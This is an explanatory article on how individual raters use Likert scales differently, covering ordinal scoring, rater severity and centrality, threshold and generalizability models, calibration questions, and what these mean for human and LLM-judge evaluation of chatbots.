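# Why one score cannot stand for every rater: differences in how people use Likert scales, and how to model them

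## What is a Likert rating, and in what ways can two raters differ?

A Likert scale is a short set of ordered answers, such as the numbers 1 to 4 or the phrases from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", from which a person picks one. The American social psychologist Rensis Likert introduced the format in 1932 to measure attitudes. Psychology, economics and medicine still depend on it. Researchers also use it to evaluate computer-generated text, asking people how good a summary or chatbot conversation is and treating their scores as a measure of quality. People who score the same text often pick different numbers. Psychologists have studied the reasons since the 1920s, and researchers have returned to the question with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because human scores are used both to train and to test these models.

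In a typical case from Microsoft, *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 250 simulated conversations in which a chatbot answers questions about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Three raters, chosen at random from a pool of 24 professionals, answered nine questions about each conversation. Eight concerned single criteria, such as how concise the chatbot was or whether its citations supported its claims. The ninth asked raters to imagine being the user and rate their overall satisfaction from 1 to 4. For conciseness, each number had a description, from 1 (every response could have been shorter) to 4 (every response had the right length). For satisfaction, raters were told only that higher was better, so each had to decide what a 3 meant.

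Suppose the three raters give a conversation 2, 3 and 4. The usual next step is to average the scores and report a 3. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), which tests image generators on drawing long passages of text, does this. Three people score each image from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, and the mean over people and dimensions becomes the image's "human composite score". The paper also describes the five-point scale as "ordinal", and strictly speaking, ordinal scores should not be averaged.

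### What an average assumes

An ordinal scale only puts answers in order. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may be larger or smaller than the step from 2 to 3. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the quantity being measured. An average makes sense only if the steps are equal or nearly equal.

Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that one could replace the answers 1 to 5 with the letters A to E, or with the numbers 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, and lose no information. But relabeling the answers can change which of two averages is higher. If three raters give chatbot A scores of 2, 2 and 4 and chatbot B scores of 3, 3 and 3, B has the higher average, 3 to 2.67. If the 4 is relabeled as 7, no rater has changed an answer and the order of these answers is the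 same, but A's average rises to 3.67, which is higher than B's.

Averaging can also produce an opinion that nobody holds. In an example from Hashemi and colleagues, one rater disagrees with a statement (2) and another strongly agrees (4), so their mean is 3, or "agree". Sometimes the numbers don't even have a meaningful order. One of the Microsoft questions asked whether a conversation had the right number of exchanges, with 1 for too many, 2 for too few and 3 for about right. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that 3 belongs nearer to 1 than to 2.

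Researchers still average ratings, even though doing so assumes that the points are evenly spaced. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from the 2024 edition of CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, and found that 319 of the 527 statistical tests they could classify assumed even spacing. Of those 319, 154 were of types that researchers often choose because they seem to avoid such assumptions. The practice can reasonably be defended for Likert scales in Likert's own, narrower sense, where a researcher adds up a person's answers to several related questions and treats the total as the measurement. Statisticians still argue about that case, but they largely agree that the defence does not cover a single question, such as a 1-to-4 satisfaction rating.

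Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, used four methods to estimate how uneven the steps are in practice, with a sample of 1,268 people in the United Kingdom. In one, everyone rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, but only half were told to treat all steps as equal. The difference between the two groups' answers indicates how far people stray from equal steps without that instruction. In two others, people rated their own height and weight from "extremely short" or "extremely light" (0) to "extremely tall" or "extremely heavy" (10) and later gave the real figures, which showed how many centimetres or kilograms each step covered. In the fourth, people moved sliders on a screen to show the spacing they had in mind.

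To compare the methods, the researchers computed a single number, C:

C = √(variance of the gaps between neighbouring answers ÷ largest variance the gaps could have)

C is 0 when the gaps are equal and 1 when all the difference lies in one jump. The four estimates were mild, at 0.105 for the instruction, 0.111 for height, 0.151 for weight and 0.105 for sliders. On a scale of 1 to 4, a C of 0.15 would correspond to steps of, for example, 0.85, 0.85 and 1.3 instead of three steps of 1. In the example of the two chatbots, A could draw level with B only if C were at least about 0.19, so B would keep its lead under any spacing as mild as those the study measured.

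Kaiser and Lepinteur reached a similar conclusion when they re-ran the regressions in dozens of economics papers on wellbeing. Mild unevenness could reverse the direction of about a fifth of the results, though those with strong statistical support were much less likely to reverse. Comparisons of size were unreliable, and the estimated value of a job relative to income could change tenfold. If the same holds for ratings of text, an average is a fair guide to which of two chatbots people prefer when the gap is clear, but a poor guide to how much bigger one improvement is than another.

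But the study is about people in general. Three of its four methods pool the respondents, so if one person stretches the top of the scale and another stretches the bottom, the pooled curve can be nearly straight. The researchers mention the separate problem of whether one person's 6 equals another's, but set it aside. Their slider results do suggest that people differ. About 42% of respondents described their own use of the scale as linear, 11% picked a curve that bends one way, 9% chose the opposite bend, and 30% drew a shape of their own.

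### Taste, weighting and numbers

Hashemi and colleagues distinguish three ways reasonable raters can differ. Raters may like different properties in a text, combine those properties differently into an overall view, or express that view with different numbers.

Two raters can differ in taste. Suppose Ann and Ben read the same chatbot answer about a firewall setting. The answer is correct, cites its sources and runs to six paragraphs. Ann may dislike the length because she wants a quick fix, while Ben may like it because he wants to understand the setting. Hashemi and colleagues mention other preferences, such as formal or informal writing and text written for novices or experts.

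Suppose instead that both find the answer accurate but too long. Ann may consider the length a minor flaw in an accurate answer, while Ben may think that an answer nobody finishes reading has failed, however accurate it is. They would agree if asked about each criterion separately, but they disagree on the overall rating because they weigh the criteria differently.

Or they may agree on everything about the answer, including that it is good but not remarkable, and still give it different numbers. Ann keeps 4 for answers she could not improve and 3 for ones she would happily send to a colleague, so she gives this one a 2. Ben gives a 4 to any answer that solves the problem. A reader who sees only the 2 and the 4 cannot tell whether Ann and Ben disagree about the answer or just use the scale differently. These cases call for different responses, because we can in principle convert between two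 ways of using the scale, but no conversion can remove a real disagreement, such as one over Ann's dislike of a six-paragraph answer.

### An opinion cut into scores

Statisticians have a standard picture for the step from opinion to number. They suppose that a rater's opinion of a text is a point on a continuous line, running from terrible to excellent. Nobody observes this point, which makes it a latent variable, a quantity that researchers can only infer from the scores. Cut points along the line, called thresholds, divide it into segments, one for each score. A scale with four answers needs three thresholds, t₁ < t₂ < t₃. If q is the opinion, then:

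- the score is 1 if q ≤ t₁
- the score is 2 if t₁ < q ≤ t₂
- the score is 3 if t₂ < q ≤ t₃
- the score is 4 if q > t₃

The thresholds need not be evenly spaced. Syiem and Velloso note that a person may move easily from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale but reserve the 5 for something exceptional, which puts the last threshold far to the right.

Thresholds can also differ between raters. Suppose Ann's are at −0.5, 0.6 and 1.5, and Ben's are at −2.0, −1.0 and 0.2, on a line where 0 is a middling text. The table shows their scores for four conversations on which they have the same opinion.

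| Shared opinion (q) | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 4 | 4 |

The second row is the firewall answer, which Ann scored 2 and Ben scored 4 although they had the same opinion of it. Down the rows, the gap between their scores goes from one point to two, back to one and then to zero, so adding the same number to each of Ann's scores would not produce Ben's. Ben's scores also contain less information at the top of the scale. He thinks the last conversation is better than the second, but the scale has no higher score for him to give it.

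We can estimate a rater's thresholds from how often they give each score. Suppose the rater's opinions over many texts follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If 10% of the scores are 1s, the first threshold is −1.28, because 10% of the distribution lies below that point. If another 15% are 2s, the second threshold is −0.67, because 25% of the distribution lies below it. This calculation comes from Syiem and Velloso, who use it to explain thresholds for a group of respondents. In practice, software estimates the thresholds together with the model's other parameters.

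The assumption about the bell curve matters because the scores alone do not fix the position or stretch of any rater's line, so some further convention has to. If a rater's opinion of every text were half a unit lower than Ann's, and all of that rater's thresholds were also half a unit lower, the two would always give identical scores. Hashemi and colleagues run into this problem when they sketch a version of their model with separate thresholds for each rater. They suggest that the underlying opinions might be easier to compare across raters than the raw scores are, if the raters differ mainly in their thresholds.

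The threshold picture also simplifies the psychology. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, stresses that raters construct a judgement from their experience, their expectations and their reading of what each category means, rather than passively converting a performance into a score. A rater may not have a finished opinion before looking at the scale. The picture is still useful because it separates what a rater thinks of a text from the number the rater writes down.

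### The names of the habits

Psychologists call systematic patterns of this sort rater effects. Three of them come up constantly.

**Severity** is a tendency to give lower scores than other raters for the same quality; its opposite is leniency. Ann is more severe than Ben because each of her thresholds lies to the right of his. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) warn in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that two equally good systems can receive different ratings because one was scored by a harsher rater. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reviewed more than 20 studies in *Rating the Ratings* and found that the most popular test of leniency was whether a rater's average exceeded the middle of the scale. By that test, a rater who gives a good chatbot the high scores it deserves is lenient. Comparing raters who scored the same texts avoids this problem, but it cannot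 reveal whether the whole group is too generous.

**Centrality** is a tendency to keep to the middle of the scale, and **extremity** is a tendency to use its ends. A rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 is central. In the threshold picture with four answers, a central rater might have thresholds at −2, 0 and 2. If the opinions follow the bell curve, about 95% of this rater's scores will be 2s and 3s. If the outer thresholds move in to −0.3 and 0.3, the same opinions produce 1s and 4s about three quarters of the time. Saal and colleagues warn against confusing centrality with a narrow range. A rater who gives nearly every conversation a 4 out of 4 also fails to tell texts apart, but isn't central because the scores are at the top of the scale.

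The **halo effect** arises when a rater's overall impression influences their answers on every criterion. For example, a rater who likes a chatbot's fluent writing might also give its citations a 4 without opening them. The classic evidence comes from Edward Thorndike in 1920. According to the early handbook *Procedures in employment psychology*, he found that when one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated at .58 with those for leadership, .64 with character and .51 with physique. These correlations alone do not prove a halo effect, because good qualities may really occur together. According to Saal and colleagues, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson held that only an experiment can demonstrate the strong form of the effect, in which the general impression changes judgements that the rater had enough information to make independently.

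The vocabulary for rater differences is older than Likert's scale. By 1922 Kingsbury had described halo, "high" and "low" raters, and a fear of making distinctions, which is close to what researchers now call centrality. Kneeland introduced the word "lenient" in 1929. In 1931 Ford added "severe" and proposed a statistical correction to remove both tendencies from the scores. Much of this work concerned people rating other people, such as officers judging soldiers.

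That origin still shapes the terms. Eckes, who writes about language examinations, defines rater effects as a source of *unwanted* variability. This makes sense when an examination board has decided what good writing is and wants every examiner to apply the same standard. No board sets a standard for satisfaction with a chatbot, so the terms can mislabel a difference in taste. If most of the conversations in a study are long-winded, a rater who dislikes long answers will give low scores to nearly all of them and look severe. The same rater may not look severe when scoring short answers.

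## Why can no single score match every rater?

If two raters give the same text a 2 and a 4, any single score for that text is wrong for at least one of them, however good the scoring method and whatever the raters' reasons. Most automatic scoring has this problem because it produces a rater-independent score, one that depends only on the text. For example, an LLM judge, a large language model that scores texts in place of people, usually receives the text but no information about whose opinion it should predict.

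### The error floor

Mean squared error, a common measure of prediction error, is the average of the squared differences between predictions and real scores. Suppose three raters give a text 2, 3 and 4. A prediction of 3 is off by 1, 0 and 1, so its mean squared error is 0.67. A prediction of 2.5 has a larger error, 0.92. The mean, 3, gives the lowest error of any single prediction, and that error equals the variance of the three scores.

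In general, if the raters' scores for a text have mean m and variance v, then for any prediction f:

mean squared error = (m − f)² + v

A better prediction can shrink the first term to zero, but it cannot change v, which does not depend on f. The error of a rater-independent score, averaged over many texts, therefore cannot fall below the average variance of the raters' scores for the same text.

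Squared error treats the steps of the scale as even, but other measures also have a minimum error that no single score can get below. If only exact matches count, the best prediction is the most common answer, and it still misses everyone who gave a different one. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled with emotions. It estimates that at least about 33% of the error there is irreducible given how people's labels vary, though the figure depends heavily on the method.

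Hashemi and colleagues estimated a rough floor on prediction error for their chatbot conversations. They trained a model to predict a rater's overall satisfaction from the other raters' answers to the eight narrower questions, with no information about the rater. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.49 points on the scale of 1 to 4, compared with 0.82 for guessing the average every time. Their full system, which learns each rater's habits but sees no human answers about the conversation, reached 0.40. The true floor may be lower than 0.49 because most conversations had only two other raters.

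A rater-independent score also has only one distribution, meaning how often each score occurs across all the texts. If two raters score the same texts and one gives mostly 4s while the other gives mostly 2s, that distribution can match at most one of theirs. Hashemi and colleagues make this argument about their own raters, whose distributions differed widely. Some of that difference may be chance, because the raters scored different conversations, about 31 each on average.

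### Two pairs of raters

How much information a single score loses, and how easily we can recover it, depends on how the raters disagree. Suppose raters A and B both score the same set of texts, half of them good and half poor.

| Text | Rater A | Rater B | Best common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Poor | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The best common score is off by 1 every time, so its mean squared error is 1. The scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 occur equally often, so their variance is 1.25. The common score therefore explains 0.25 of 1.25, or 20% of the variance, even though A and B agree about which texts are better. Adding 1 to the common score when predicting A and subtracting 1 when predicting B makes every prediction correct.

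Suppose raters C and D have opposite preferences. C gives 4 to short texts and 1 to long ones, and D does the reverse. Every text then averages 2.5, so the best common score for each text is 2.5. That score misses every rating by 1.5 and explains none of the variance. If half the texts are short, C and D also both average 2.5, so an offset for each rater doesn't help. To predict their scores, we have to know who is rating and what that person likes.

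C and D also have identical score distributions, half 4s and half 1s. A system that gives 4 to short texts and 1 to long ones would match both distributions. It would predict all of C's scores correctly but miss each of D's by 3, for a mean squared error of 4.5 across the two raters, twice that of answering 2.5 every time. Matching distributions therefore do not prove that one score can fit everyone, although different distributions do prove that it cannot.

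Real disagreements are rarely so stark, but raters sometimes take opposite sides on an item. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) introduces an "Opposition Index" to find such items and applies it to three datasets. Models that predicted disagreement from the item alone did worse on these items and often underestimated how opposed the raters were.

### Four parts of a score

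Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed in the 1960s to study the reliability of tests, offers a way to describe mixtures of these cases. Applied to ratings of text, it treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + text + rater + rater-by-text + occasion

The text part is how far a text's average over all raters lies above or below the overall mean. The rater part is how far a rater's average over all texts lies above or below that mean. The rater-by-text part is a rater's lasting reaction to a particular text, beyond what the text and rater parts predict. The occasion part is whatever would change if the same rater scored the same text again, for example because of tiredness or mood. If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores.

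| Source of variance | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.25 | 0 |
| Rater | 1 | 0 |
| Rater-by-text | 0 | 2.25 |
| Occasion | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.25 | 2.25 |

These figures treat each pair as the whole population of raters. A rater-independent score can capture only the text row, and the other three rows add up to the error floor. Adding an offset for each rater removes the rater row from that error. Removing the rater-by-text row requires a model of what each rater likes, and the occasion row still remains.

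Verhelst (2004) explains in *Generalizability Theory* that the last two parts cannot be told apart when there is only one score per rater and text. If C gives a short text a 4, that may reflect a lasting preference or a good mood that morning. Repeat ratings can separate the two. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (2018), people rated the same faces twice. For how dominant a face looked, a rater's first and second ratings correlated at .62 on average, while those of two different raters correlated at .37. For gender, the figures were .87 and .79.

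We can read these correlations roughly as shares of variance, excluding differences in severity, which do not affect correlations. For dominance, raters share about 37% of the variance, another 25% is personal but stable, and 38% changes from one occasion to the next. For gender, the stable personal share is only 8%. The personal shares may be somewhat too high, because people who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a similar result for choices between two options. The rate at which different people contradict each other, minus the rate at which people contradict themselves, measures lasting differences between people.

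The split does not separate differences in taste from differences in how raters use the scale. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* therefore treats the rater part as ambiguous and counts only the interaction between rater and target as personal taste. But with Likert ratings, differences in scale use can also appear in that interaction. The uneven gap between Ann's and Ben's scores in the previous section would count as rater-by-text variance, although only their thresholds differed.

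### When averaging is safe

If A and B score every text, B's severity lowers all the averages equally, so every good text still averages higher than every poor one. Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, makes the same point with soldiers who are timed loading a revolver. An observer who is slow to stop the watch adds to everyone's time but doesn't change their order. The order changes only if observers disagree about which soldier was faster.

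So whether rater differences matter depends on how people will use the score. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, distinguishes relative error, which can change the order of the texts, from absolute error, which also includes shifts shared by all of them. A rater's severity doesn't affect the ranking when every rater scores every text, but if a text needs a 3 to pass, A would pass every text in the example and B would pass none.

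Sometimes the variance due to raters is so small that one rater is enough. Verhelst reports a check from the first round of PISA, the international school tests, in which four raters marked the same students' answers to 15 reading questions. In all five countries shown, differences in severity and leniency towards particular students or questions came to less than 0.5% of the variance. PISA had detailed marking rules and checked that raters followed them. Because of this result, the organisers let a single rater mark the remaining answers. Verhelst cautions that raters could still have disagreed unsystematically, because the residual, which was 3% to 8% of the variance, would include such disagreement.

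With C and D, the average is much less useful. Suppose half of all raters are like C and half like D, and a researcher picks three at random. The panel must contain more of one kind than the other, so one length of text will always score higher. Two Cs and a D give short texts an average of 3 and long texts a 2, and two Ds and a C give the opposite. A larger panel would bring both averages closer to 2.5. That is a better estimate of the average opinion, but it predicts individual raters' scores no better, so the error floor stays the same.

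A stable ranking of systems is weak evidence that raters agree about single texts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares groups of raters and finds that the groups disagree widely on individual items, while the ranking of six models barely changes. The ranking was stable partly because the six models were far apart, so it may not be as stable for a longer list of closely matched models.

### Who rated which texts

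Severity cancels out only if the systems under comparison get the same mix of raters. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, each producing half good texts and half poor ones. A's scores average 3.5 for either chatbot, and B's average 1.5. If A happens to supply 80% of the first chatbot's ratings and 20% of the second's, their means are:

- first chatbot: 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 3.1
- second chatbot: 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.9

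With balanced assignment, both chatbots score 2.5. The false gap of 1.2 points is larger than the difference either rater sees between a good text and a poor one. With the same 80/20 split, a chatbot that wrote only poor texts would score 2.6, and one that wrote only good texts would score 2.4. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions would not remove the error and would make the wrong answer look more certain.

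In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) used three LLM judges to score 28 chatbots as emotional companions. LLM judges tend to favour models from their own company, so a common precaution is to drop the judge that shares a maker with the chatbot. But the judges differed in severity by up to 0.95 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and the most severe was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. With the same-company judge dropped, two milder judges scored Claude Opus 4.8, and it averaged 8.43. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost a milder judge, kept the severe one and averaged 8.30. After the researchers subtracted each judge's estimated severity, the order reversed, with GPT-5.5 at 8.29 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.20. They could not statistically separate the top models in their final ranking, so the fair conclusion is a tie, and Claude's apparent lead came from the choice of judges.

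Assigning raters at random removes this bias on average, but not in every study. If a coin toss decides whether A or B rates each text, and each chatbot has 100 texts, the imbalance alone produces a gap with a standard deviation of about 0.14 points. Giving each rater the same number of texts from every chatbot removes the bias entirely for A and B.

Raters C and D can make a comparison misleading even when each sees equally many texts from each chatbot. C gives short answers a 4 and long ones a 1, and D does the opposite. Suppose some questions call for short answers and others for long ones, and both chatbots answer accordingly. If C rates the first chatbot's short answers and the second's long ones, and D rates the rest, the first chatbot gets only 4s and the second only 1s. The solution is to have the same person rate both chatbots' answers to the same question.

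Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested these arrangements on machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators had marked errors in the output of up to 15 systems, and three translators had rated every translation of each document. The researchers drew thousands of ratings from this data to simulate smaller studies, and measured stability as how often a second study confirmed all the significant differences found in the first. Balancing raters across systems improved stability considerably. Giving one rater all the translations of the same document generally improved it further, and for English to German roughly doubled it compared with unrestricted assignment. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) uses the same design, with three raters for each document.

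Even this design fails if the systems differ in the quality the raters disagree about. If one chatbot always writes short answers and the other always writes long ones, C will prefer the first on every question and D the second. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only more judges, not more test items, can reduce this kind of variance between systems and judges. Riley and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of ratings, scoring each document once worked better than scoring half as many documents twice. But their balanced studies spread the work over six or seven translators in either case, so scoring more documents did not mean using fewer raters.

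## How differently do people use the same scale?

A rater who gives many low scores may be severe, may dislike that kind of text, or may have read worse texts than other raters did. Ordinary ratings do not separate these explanations. Researchers can remove differences in the texts by having everyone rate the same items, and can remove most of the effect of personal taste by asking questions that have the same true answer for everyone.

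### Chatbot conversations

Hashemi and colleagues plotted how often each rater gave each satisfaction score, and the curves had very different shapes. The 24 raters supplied 741 usable ratings in total, and the plot includes only the raters who scored at least 30 conversations.

Random assignment rules out any systematic reason for one rater to get worse conversations than another, such as choosing harder topics. But the conversations came from five versions of the chatbot and varied in quality, so a rater with about 31 of them might still get more bad ones than another rater by chance.

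Even if all 24 raters had identical habits, their average scores would differ by chance. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.82 points, which is also the typical error of guessing the average every time. Averages over 31 conversations would therefore have a standard deviation of 0.82 ÷ √31, or about 0.15 points, and the highest and lowest of the 24 averages would typically be almost 0.6 points apart.

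The shape of a rater's distribution is uncertain too. If 40% of all scores were 4s, a rater with ordinary habits who scored 31 conversations could easily give 4s to anywhere from 23% to 57% of them, but would almost never give no 4s at all. So luck can explain moderate differences between two raters' curves, but not extreme ones. The number of conversations per rater varied, with a standard deviation of 13, so some raters probably scored fewer than 20, and we know less about their habits.

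### The same 20 sentence pairs

This kind of luck disappears when everyone rates the same items. *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (Gantt, Kane and White, 2020) plots such ratings from a dataset by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski. Raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "it happened" follows from "someone knew that it happened", but doesn't necessarily follow from "someone thought that it happened". They answered on a slider that ran from −50, for a clear contradiction, to 50, for a sentence that clearly follows.

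Everyone in the plot rated the same 20 pairs, so the items can't explain why their distributions varied widely. As with Ann's 2 and Ben's 4, we can't tell from the ratings alone whether people understood the sentences differently or understood them the same way but put the slider in different places. Gantt and colleagues consider both possible.

The researchers also estimated the size of such habits in a larger dataset, in which 507 people labelled sentence pairs as contradiction, neutral or entailment (the second sentence follows from the first). Ten people labelled each pair. The researchers' model gives each person a leaning towards each label that does not depend on the sentences. If the sentences gave no clue, a person with no leanings would choose each label a third of the time. The model estimates that, in that case, a quarter of the raters would choose "neutral" less than 23% of the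 time and another quarter more than 42% of the time. The spread was almost as wide for the other two labels.

The raters' leanings did not follow the order of the labels, even though a preference for "neutral", the middle answer, looks like a difference in centrality. Raters who favoured "neutral" avoided "contradiction" more strongly than raters who favoured "entailment" did, although "neutral" is closer to "contradiction" in that order. Gantt and colleagues conclude that these three labels work better as separate categories than as a scale.

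### Questions with the same answer for everyone

Two people who rate the same sentence pair may still have different opinions of it. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, the economists Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this possibility with calibration questions, which ask about something that should be the same for every respondent. They wanted to know whether one person's 70 out of 100 for happiness means the same as another's. One calibration question shows a grey circle and asks how dark it is, from 0 ("lowest level possible") to 100 ("highest level possible"). If one person answers 70 and another 55, the difference should come from how they use the scale, apart from random error, because both saw the same circle.

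The researchers recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and analysed answers from the 3,358 who passed quality checks. Each person answered 18 calibration questions. Nine were visual questions about the darkness of circles, the curviness of lines and the size of regions on an imaginary continent. The researchers avoided properties with natural units, such as the percentage of a circle that is shaded. The other nine were vignettes, short descriptions of situations that respondents imagined in their own lives, such as having a good or a poor memory. Each topic had a low, a medium and a high version, so the researchers could see how far apart each person placed them.

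Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's scale use with two numbers, a shifter and a stretcher:

rating = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (average rating − 60) + error

The average rating is the mean of all respondents' answers to the same question. The 60 is the researchers' estimate of the point around which people spread out or compress their answers. Someone with average habits has a shifter of 0 and a stretcher of 1. Someone with a positive shifter gives higher ratings than other people, much like leniency, and someone with a stretcher below 1 stays closer to 60, much like centrality. The table shows how three people with a shifter of 0 would rate three circles, ignoring error.

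| Average rating of the circle | Stretcher 0.4 | Stretcher 1 | Stretcher 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 48 | 30 | 12 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 68 | 80 | 92 |

To estimate the two numbers, the researchers plotted each person's 18 answers against the average answers and fitted a straight line. The slope is the stretcher, and the height of the line at 60 gives the shifter. Random error in these estimates makes people look more different than they are, so the researchers used another statistical model to estimate how much people really differ.

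That spread was large. The shifter had a standard deviation of 7.87 points, so about one person in six gives ratings at least 8 points higher than average. On a scale of 1 to 4, the standard deviation would be about 0.24 points if people shift by the same proportion. The stretcher lay between 0.4 and 1.6 for 95% of people, and the table shows these two extremes. A person with a stretcher of 0.4 puts the lightest and darkest circles 20 points apart, compared with 80 points for a person with a stretcher of 1.6.

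Random error was even larger. The main error term had a standard deviation of 16 points, twice that of the shifter, so we can learn little about a person's habits from one surprising answer. Removing both error and differences in scale use cut the variance of answers to four standard wellbeing questions, such as life satisfaction, by more than half. Scale use accounted for only about a fifth of that reduction, or a little over a tenth of the original variance.

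How widely people spread their ratings was more stable over time than how high the ratings were. When 2,472 of the respondents answered the same calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, 89% of the variance in the stretcher had persisted, compared with about 55% for the shifter.

Scale use was only weakly related to demographics. People who attended religious services more than once a week had shifters about 3 points higher than those who never went, other things being equal, and they spread their answers less. Unemployed people spread their answers more than people with full-time jobs. But all the demographic variables together explained only 7% of the variance in the shifter and 14% in the stretcher.

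### Can we trust the calibration?

The method assumes that everyone perceives a calibration question in the same way. This is plausible for a grey circle, although screens differ in brightness. It is less plausible for a vignette, because people fill in missing details from their own lives, as the researchers told them to do. Respondents also make mistakes, and they put the three versions of a question in the intended order only 68% of the time.

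The method also assumes that people's rating habits carry over from the calibration questions to the questions researchers care about. The evidence for this is weaker for the circles than for the vignettes. People who gave higher ratings on the visual questions rated their own wellbeing only slightly higher, with a correlation of .12. The correlation for the vignettes was .39, though some of that may arise because happier people imagine happier versions of the vignettes.

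The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) presents two expert reviews of the study, both very favourable. One is by Caspar Kaiser, who also co-wrote the study of uneven steps between answers. He doubts that a single question can satisfy both assumptions, since objective questions do better on the first and questions about wellbeing do better on the second. Kaiser (2026) suggests repeating the analysis with different sets of calibration questions. If the results barely change, the assumption of shared perception is probably close to true.

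Benjamin and colleagues measured how far people's habits carry over from one topic to another, using 388 calibration questions on 60 topics. On average, a person's general habits explained about three fifths of the differences in scale use on any one topic, and the rest was specific to the topic. If the same is true of ratings of text, a rater's answers about circles would be a useful but incomplete guide to how that rater scores chatbots.

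Ratings of height and weight also suggest that the method measures something real. Respondents rated their own height from 0 to 100 and separately gave it in feet and inches. In standardised units, where 1 would be a perfect match, the relationship between the two rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after the researchers adjusted for scale use and error. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91.

The other reviewer, Alberto Prati, worries that most surveys have room for no more than two or three calibration questions, and that it is unclear how well the method works with so few. In reply, the researchers singled out this question as one to consider in their revision. The problem may be less serious for professional raters, who already answer nine questions about each of dozens of conversations. But a panel of 24 is much too small to estimate the average answers as precisely as 3,358 people can. Kaiser also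 wants to know whether the results hold outside a sample of American online workers.

A straight line can't describe every rater's habits either. Barrington-Leigh (2026), in *Does life-satisfaction inequality measure societal inequality?*, points out that a substantial share of people use only 0, 5 and 10 on a scale of 0 to 10. Such a person might give two similar texts a 5 and a 10, and no choice of shifter and stretcher would recover how close the texts were.

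### Using the scale and responding to severity

Someone who picks scores at random can use the whole scale, so using all of it doesn't make a rater good. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) therefore try to measure whether raters' scores increase with the severity of what they are rating. They study ratings of harmful content on a scale from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful).

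Nobody can observe true severity, so the researchers compare the scores with a yes-or-no judgement of whether each item is harmful. This reference judgement comes either from trained raters who follow written guidelines or from the other ordinary raters. In the second case, the researchers turn the other raters' scores into yes-or-no judgements at each of four cut-offs and average the results.

Their first measure, monotonic precision area, concerns ordering. For each score, they calculate the share of items with that score that the reference counts as harmful. If a rater responds to severity, this share should rise with every step from 0 to 4. The gain at a score s is:

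gain(s) = sum, over every lower score i, of [share(s) − highest share among scores 0 to i]

The measure adds up the gains and divides by 6, the largest possible total on this scale. A score the rater never uses adds nothing, and a negative total counts as 0.

The second measure, weighted recall area, shows how well scores separate harmful items from harmless ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as failures.

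The table applies both formulas to three imaginary raters, for a set of items of which half are harmful.

| Rater | Ordering | Telling apart |
|---|---|---|
| Picks each score from 0 to 4 equally often, at random | 0 | 0.40 |
| Gives every harmless item a 0 and every harmful item a 4 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Uses each score equally often, with harmful shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The first and third raters have exactly the same score distribution, but only the third responds to severity.

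The ordering measure can be low even for a rater who never makes a mistake. The second rater gets only 0.17 because three of the five scores go unused, which Mishra and colleagues list as a possible reason for a low value. The other measure also depends on scale use. In a simulation with 30 raters and 1,000 items, the researchers lowered some of the higher scores, as severe raters of quality might do. Ordering hardly changed, but the ability to tell items apart fell considerably, because more harmful and harmless items ended up with the same score. The two measures together are more informative than a score distribution, but neither completely separates scale use from attention to severity.

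The researchers applied the measures to two public datasets. In the first, people from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity rated AI-generated images shown with their prompts. The analysis used each group's most common score for an image. With the trained raters as the reference, the Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest values for ordering, but they told harmful images from harmless ones about as well as the other groups. For sexual images, for example, Latinx raters as a whole scored 0.34 on ordering and 0.62 on telling the images apart, compared with 0.45 and 0.64 for White raters.

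When the other ordinary raters supplied the reference instead, the groups of Black raters had the lowest values on both measures, although they had not stood out before. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgement may miss harms that marginalised groups notice, while the guidelines may cover them. A low value can therefore mean that a group's judgement of severity differs from the reference, rather than that the group pays less attention. The researchers warn against using the measures to exclude groups.

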